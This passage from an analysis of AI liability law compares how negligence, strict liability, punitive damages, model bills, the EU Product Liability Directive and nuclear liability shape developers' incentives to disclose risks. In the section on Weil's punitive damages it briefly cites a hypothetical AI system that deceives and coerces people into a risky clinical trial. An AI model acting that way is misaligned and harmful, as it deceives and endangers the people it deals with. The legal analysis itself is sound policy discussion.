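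| Standard | Silent company's expected loss | Candid company's expected loss | Cost of candor | Does the $12 million test and fix pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to mitigate known risks | $10 million | $40 million | $30 million | No |
| Ordinary negligence | $30 million | $40 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Strict liability | $80 million | $80 million | $0 | Yes |

In the last row, candor doesn't add to the company's expected liability, because its expected liability if it stays silent is now much higher. The jury doesn't need to hear what the company knew, so the company has no reason to hide it. The company also has a stronger reason to find the weakness, because it will pay for an attack whether or not it tested. The families' expected compensation rises from $30 million to $80 million, against an expected harm of $100 million.

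The table leaves out several ways a statement can still hurt the company. Most directly, it can help prove causation. A memo describing the exact technique that the attacker later used could help the families trace a hospital attack to the model, whereas a vague forecast of catastrophe would not. If the memo raised their chance of winning from 80% to 85%, it would cost the company $5 million. In the earlier figures for negligence, a memo that specific cost $30 million because it raised the company's chance of losing by thirty points, while the interview in the table raises it by only ten.

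Causation can be hard to prove when several businesses, a user and an unpredictable AI system contributed to the harm. In an example from Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a business builds an agent on an open model hosted in the cloud, and the agent harms another company. The model's maker, the cloud provider, the business and the user could all blame each other. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes the common claim that AI's unpredictability prevents the legal requirements for causation from being met.

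In the hospital case, the company would also argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. Courts have sometimes rejected that argument where the activity was dangerous enough. In 1973 thieves blew up an explosives storage site near Anchorage to conceal their theft, and Alaska's Supreme Court later ruled that the companies responsible for the site were strictly liable for the damage.

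Punitive damages are a larger gap in the protection. Under strict liability, families can win compensation without proving what the company knew, but to win punitive damages they still have to prove recklessness or something worse, and for that they need the chief executive's interview and the engineers' emails. Strict liability alone would not reduce the $5 million to $15 million that the interview added to expected punitive damages in the base example. To keep candor from adding to a company's liability, a legislature would also have to restrict punitive damages or stop plaintiffs from using risk statements to obtain them.

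Insurers also read what companies say, and may respond to a forecast of catastrophe by raising the premium or excluding the danger from the policy. Trout and colleagues report that insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI. A company that stays quiet risks losing its coverage, because in California an insurer can rescind a policy if the applicant concealed a material fact, even unintentionally. The company therefore has to describe its dangers candidly in the application, which the families may be able to get in discovery. After an accident, the insurer may want less candor, since liability policies commonly forbid the policyholder to accept responsibility without the insurer's consent.

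### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts can impose strict liability without a new statute for activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Blasting is the standard example. Many courts use six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by judges and scholars. These courts ask how likely the activity is to cause harm, how great the harm would be, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. A later version of the *Restatement* has only two conditions: the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be common.

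Both versions give weight to whether care would be enough to prevent the harm. In 1979 a toxic chemical leaked from a railroad tank car near Chicago, and the railroad argued that shipping such chemicals through a city was abnormally dangerous. A federal appeals court disagreed in 1990, because careful maintenance of the car would have prevented the leak and negligence law already gave companies a reason to be careful.

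Strict liability therefore depends on whether frontier AI is more like dynamite or more like the tank car, and developers' own statements bear on the answer. If a chief executive says that nobody knows how to control advanced AI reliably, the families can argue that reasonable care cannot remove the risk. The nonprofits suing five companies are already collecting such statements. A developer that insists its safeguards are sufficient weakens the case for strict liability, but the families can claim negligence if it failed to apply them.

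One statement probably has a small effect. Suppose the interview raises the chance that a court imposes strict liability from 5% to 10%, and that strict liability would raise the families' chance of winning from 30% to 80%. The interview then adds 0.01 × $10 billion × 0.05 × 0.50, or $2.5 million, to the company's expected liability. But a ruling that AI development is abnormally dangerous would influence later cases against the whole industry, so competitors also have a reason to want the chief executive to say less.

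"Common usage" is a further obstacle. Millions of people use AI every day, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so the result may depend on whether a court considers using AI or building it. Judges usually decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, so a dramatic quotation is less useful than it would be before a jury.

A legislature could declare in advance, by statute, that training and releasing frontier models is abnormally dangerous. Courts would then not need an executive's admission to reach that conclusion, so candor would no longer carry this legal risk.

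### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, now at the University of Houston, has made the best-known academic case for strict liability for AI catastrophes. He told Bloomberg that under current law an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable", Stanciuc reports. One reason is that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own.

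Weil's 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that courts or legislatures should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. But even strict liability fails for the worst disasters, because no developer could pay for them and some would leave no court to order payment. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages in cases where the harm was smaller but could easily have been much worse. The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, an introduction to an interview with Weil, calls this his "most provocative proposal".

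In one of Weil's examples, an AI system has trouble recruiting people for a clinical trial of a risky drug, so it deceives and coerces them into taking part, and some are harmed. The developer can afford to compensate these victims. But when it released the system, it did not know that the failure would be so limited, and a more capable system with the same fault might have caused a catastrophe. Ordinary compensation does not cover that larger risk. Weil would make the developer pay for it, even if nobody at the company had been malicious or reckless.

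The size of the punitive award depends on the estimate of the risk. Suppose releasing a model creates a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million. If the release also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident for which the company has to pay, a court can make the company pay for the full risk on average by adding punitive damages after the smaller accident. Those damages would be $100 million ÷ 0.01, or $10 billion.

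This could penalize a high public estimate more heavily than any existing rule. Suppose the chief executive has said that the chance of disaster is one in 1,000, and the jury adopts that figure. The punitive award rises by $90 billion, to $100 billion. If the company has a 1% chance of having to pay, the remark costs it $900 million on average. An estimate of 10% would imply an award of $10 trillion. A competitor that had an equally dangerous model but had given no public estimate would pay far less.

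The proposal doesn't have to work that way. The award is meant to reflect the actual risk when the company acted, and a chief executive's guess is poor evidence of that. A court could rely on independent experts, or a public agency could publish estimates for models of different capability. But giving the executive's figure even a little weight matters. If the jury gives it 1% of the weight and gives the rest to an independent estimate of one in 10,000, the award rises from $10 billion to $10.9 billion, and the remark costs $9 million, almost as much as in the base example. A legislature adopting Weil's plan would therefore need to bar the use of developers' own public estimates in calculating the award. The internal test results behind those estimates would be better evidence.

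Courts would also have to accept estimates much like the extinction probabilities that Judge Gonzalez Rogers kept out of Musk's trial. The Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages are another obstacle. If the clinical trial's victims suffered $5 million in harm, a $10 billion punitive award would be 2,000 times the compensation. The court has let juries consider the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused the plaintiff. But in 2007 it held that a jury may not punish a company directly for harming people outside the case, and most victims of Weil's hypothetical catastrophe would be outside it.

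### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model state law that would impose strict liability. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, declares frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity and makes developers liable for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". The act defines catastrophic harm as 100 deaths, serious injury to 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths, injuries and property damage can come from one event or accumulate over 12 months.

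The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that fault is the wrong test because victims cannot see the evidence of it. Design, training and safety decisions are "locked inside a few frontier AI developers' labs". The paper proposes making much of that evidence unnecessary. Under its proposal, developers also could not blame the model for acting autonomously or use contracts to pass the liability on to their customers.

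The bill would reduce the legal risk of candor less than its central rule suggests. It preserves every existing claim, including negligence, and has no clause on punitive damages, so the families could obtain compensation through strict liability and still search the company's emails for proof of recklessness. It also leaves harms below its thresholds to existing law. If the hospital attack killed 60 people, the families would qualify for strict liability only if a court considered the attack a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer cannot know in advance whether its first accident will meet the thresholds, so its lawyers would still plan for a negligence suit.

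A company's statements could matter even in the cases the bill covers. The bill applies only to models capable of causing catastrophic harm, and a developer's own evaluation could help prove that a model was capable of it. That matters little after a catastrophe, which is better proof. A bigger problem is the rule for developers that release a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. They are liable for harm from other people's versions only if it was "reasonably foreseeable", so a published warning about misuse becomes useful to the plaintiff again. A company that releases weights openly would therefore have more to lose from candor than one that keeps them secret.

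The Future of Life Institute has also drafted a companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, which would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Victims would have to show that a model was defective. Courts would consider whether people could control the model, whether the developer had reasonable safety measures, and how well it tested the model before release. Much of the company's conduct would therefore be relevant to the case again, along with its statements.

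But the companion bill deals better with companies that avoid putting things in writing. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer failed to produce a relevant record, the court could assume that the record would have hurt the developer's case. Courts would also consider whether the company documented any decision to release a model despite a known danger, so leaving such a decision unrecorded could weaken its defense. The bill is also one of the few proposals to give specific warnings a legal benefit, because telling customers about a model's known limitations would count in the developer's favor.

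### The CLAIM Act

In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the federal Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. That matters in the hospital case because the patients had no contract with the AI company.

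Trahan presented the draft as a response to harm caused by AI agents, so it would fit a case where an agent attacks a hospital on its own better than one where a criminal uses a model as a tool. A federal rule would encourage candor more than the ARCH Act would, because if only one state adopted strict liability, a national company would still have to prepare for negligence suits in the others, and its general counsel would keep giving the same cautious advice.

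Trahan has also introduced a bill with Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would complement strict liability, which removes much of a company's reason to hide knowledge of a danger but doesn't require the company to share it. Audits and reports would reveal some of that knowledge.

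The Trump administration has also endorsed liability, though not a new standard of fault. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Existing law is mostly negligence and product liability, so relying on it would keep a standard that makes candor legally risky, without adding rules that require disclosure.

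### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has adopted a form of strict liability that covers AI. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone who suffers injury or property damage has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. It is unclear whether a model would count as defective if a criminal used it to shut down a hospital in Lyon.

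The directive makes it easier for claimants to get evidence. Once they have shown that their case is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. This is a large change in countries without American-style discovery, and it may immediately make internal warnings more dangerous to a company.

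A company might respond by keeping fewer records, since it cannot disclose what it doesn't have. The directive limits this by letting the court presume a defect or its effect if claimants show that it was likely and the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Without good records, such as the results of careful testing, the company would struggle to rebut the presumption.

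The manufacturer has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The defense depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the company knew. This avoids the main flaw of a known-risk duty, because a company gains nothing by remaining ignorant of a danger that other researchers have already described. EU countries may exclude the defense.

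The defense still gives a company some reason to keep a new discovery secret. If its researchers find the hospital weakness first and publish it, the danger becomes part of accessible knowledge, and neither the company nor its competitors can call it undiscoverable. If they keep quiet, the company might try to use the defense after an attack. That would be a considerable risk, because a disclosure order could reveal that its own staff had found the weakness it claimed was undiscoverable. If the manufacturer continues to control a product after the sale, as with a model it updates online, the relevant period also continues, so the company cannot rely only on what scientists knew at release.

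Under American strict liability, a chief executive's warning can still multiply the award by helping to justify punitive damages. A European company avoids most of this cost because the directive provides only for compensation and most EU countries traditionally do not award punitive damages.

### Nuclear liability

Nuclear law shows how a government can combine strict liability with a limit on what the operator pays. Under the main international conventions, only the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident there, even if the operator was not careless. The operator must carry insurance, and the law may cap its liability. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act requires $500 million of private insurance for each large plant, and the operators' shared insurance brings the total to roughly $16 billion. If an accident cost more than that, Congress would decide whether to provide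 the rest.

A cap on liability could make strict liability more acceptable to AI companies without again penalizing them for candor. If the law limited the company's liability to $2 billion in the hospital example, its expected loss would be 0.01 × $2 billion × 0.80, or $16 million, whatever it had said beforehand. That is less than the $30 million a silent company expects to lose under negligence, but still more than the $12 million cost of testing and fixing the model. However, victims of a $10 billion disaster would recover at most a fifth of their losses.

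The effect of a cap depends on whether a company can lose it. International law also lets shipowners limit their liability, but not if they caused the loss recklessly and knew that it would probably result. This exception leads claimants to look for evidence of what the owner knew, just as they would under an immunity law with an exception for recklessness. A nuclear operator generally keeps its cap regardless of fault, so claimants cannot use its internal warnings to remove the cap.

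Nuclear history also gives reason to doubt that strict liability is enough to make companies candid. Japan has held nuclear operators strictly liable since 1961. In 2008, staff at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. TEPCO reported the estimate to the regulator on March 7, 2011, four days before a tsunami flooded the plant and caused three meltdowns. In 2012, the company acknowledged it had feared that stronger precautions would increase public opposition, disrupt its operations and raise the risk of lawsuits.

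TEPCO had to fear both lawsuits after an accident and lawsuits by opponents seeking to shut its reactors before one. An AI company under strict liability would be in a similar position. The ARCH Act would not stop Florida or the nonprofits from quoting the company's warnings in support of an injunction against its next model.

The strict rule applied to TEPCO but not to its executives, which gave them a further reason to be careful. Shareholders sued them for neglecting their duties, and the 2008 estimate was central to the case. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2025, finding that they could not have foreseen the disaster. The chief executive in the hospital example could also face a personal suit in which knowledge still mattered, even if it no longer affected what the company owed the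 families.

### When the company cannot pay

Liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a disaster does $1 trillion in damage and the developer has $200 billion in assets and insurance. Under any liability rule, the developer would pay at most a fifth of the loss, and most victims would go unpaid. This also limits how much a company can lose by being candid, since an embarrassing memo can't make a bankrupt company pay more, though its executives might still worry about their own liability.

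The usual reply is compulsory insurance, which provides money for victims and gives an insurer a reason to examine the model before anything goes wrong. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask about safeguards and run or require tests, because models change too quickly for past claims to predict future ones. An insurer that tested for the hospital weakness would reduce the advantage a company gains by not looking for it. The company could also tell the insurer about dangers in private, but unless a privilege protected their correspondence, the families could later ask for it.

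The available insurance coverage is too small for the worst cases. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars in coverage by 2030 if they cooperate, but their example of a catastrophe causes about $100 billion in direct damage. Over 80% of business deployments of AI depend on three companies' models, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government support for the largest risks. Fukushima shows the danger of relying on insurance alone. Japanese law required about 120 billion yen of coverage, but TEPCO, the plant's operator, has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation and needed the government's help to fund it.

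Weil's proposal for punitive damages also addresses insolvency, because it would make the developer pay for the uninsurable risk while it still can. But the damages would do little for the victims of an actual catastrophe unless a fund kept the money for them.

### Hiding the cause

Strict liability could give the company less reason to hide what it knew and more reason to hide what its model did. After the attack, a lawsuit is certain. Suppose the families have an 80% chance of proving causation with the server logs and a 20% chance without them. Under strict liability, missing logs would reduce the company's expected liability by 0.60 × $10 billion, or $6 billion. Under negligence, where the families must also prove carelessness, missing logs would lower their chance of winning from 30% to 7.5%, reducing the company's expected liability by only $2.25 billion.

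This also limits the earlier claim that strict liability gives companies a reason to test. The claim holds if investigators could trace an attack to the model whether or not the company had tested it, but not for the slow harms that worried Wagner, where the manufacturer's own research may be the only way to prove the cause. A developer that studied whether its chatbot harmed lonely teenagers might create the evidence that made it strictly liable. For such harms, strict liability could discourage research even more than negligence does.

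Destroying logs after an accident is illegal and may lead to severe court sanctions, but a company is free to keep few logs in the first place unless some law requires more. Legislation can solve this by requiring the records and penalizing companies that don't have them. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill does this, and the EU directive's presumptions have a similar effect. If missing logs led the court to presume causation, the families' chance would stay near 80%, and the company would gain nothing by losing the logs. The ARCH Act has no such rule, although it would make causation the main issue in the case. A state adopting it would do well to add the record-keeping section from the institute's other bill.

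### Innovation

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, has argued that differing state liability rules would hold back innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage, and that it is too early to apply existing injury law while the norms of AI are still forming. Weil replied to this argument in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). Weil argues more broadly that liability can adapt to new technology without new legislation, and that it rises and falls with the danger a company creates, so a harmless product costs its developer almost nothing in liability, however innovative it is.

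That reply works best if developers receive most of the benefits of their models. If a model helps scientists cure diseases and its developer earns only a small part of the value, making the developer pay for all the harm may lead it to release too little. Governments could subsidize the valuable uses directly, but a liability bill does not provide those subsidies.

In the example, strict liability adds $50 million to the silent company's expected loss. That is 0.25% of a year's revenue for a developer that brings in $20 billion annually, but half of a year's revenue for a startup that brings in $100 million, which is a good reason for the ARCH Act to apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The burden would also be much heavier if the chance of a disaster were 10% instead of 1%. The company would then expect to lose $800 million, but the victims'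 expected losses would be $1 billion, and the law is meant to discourage such a release.
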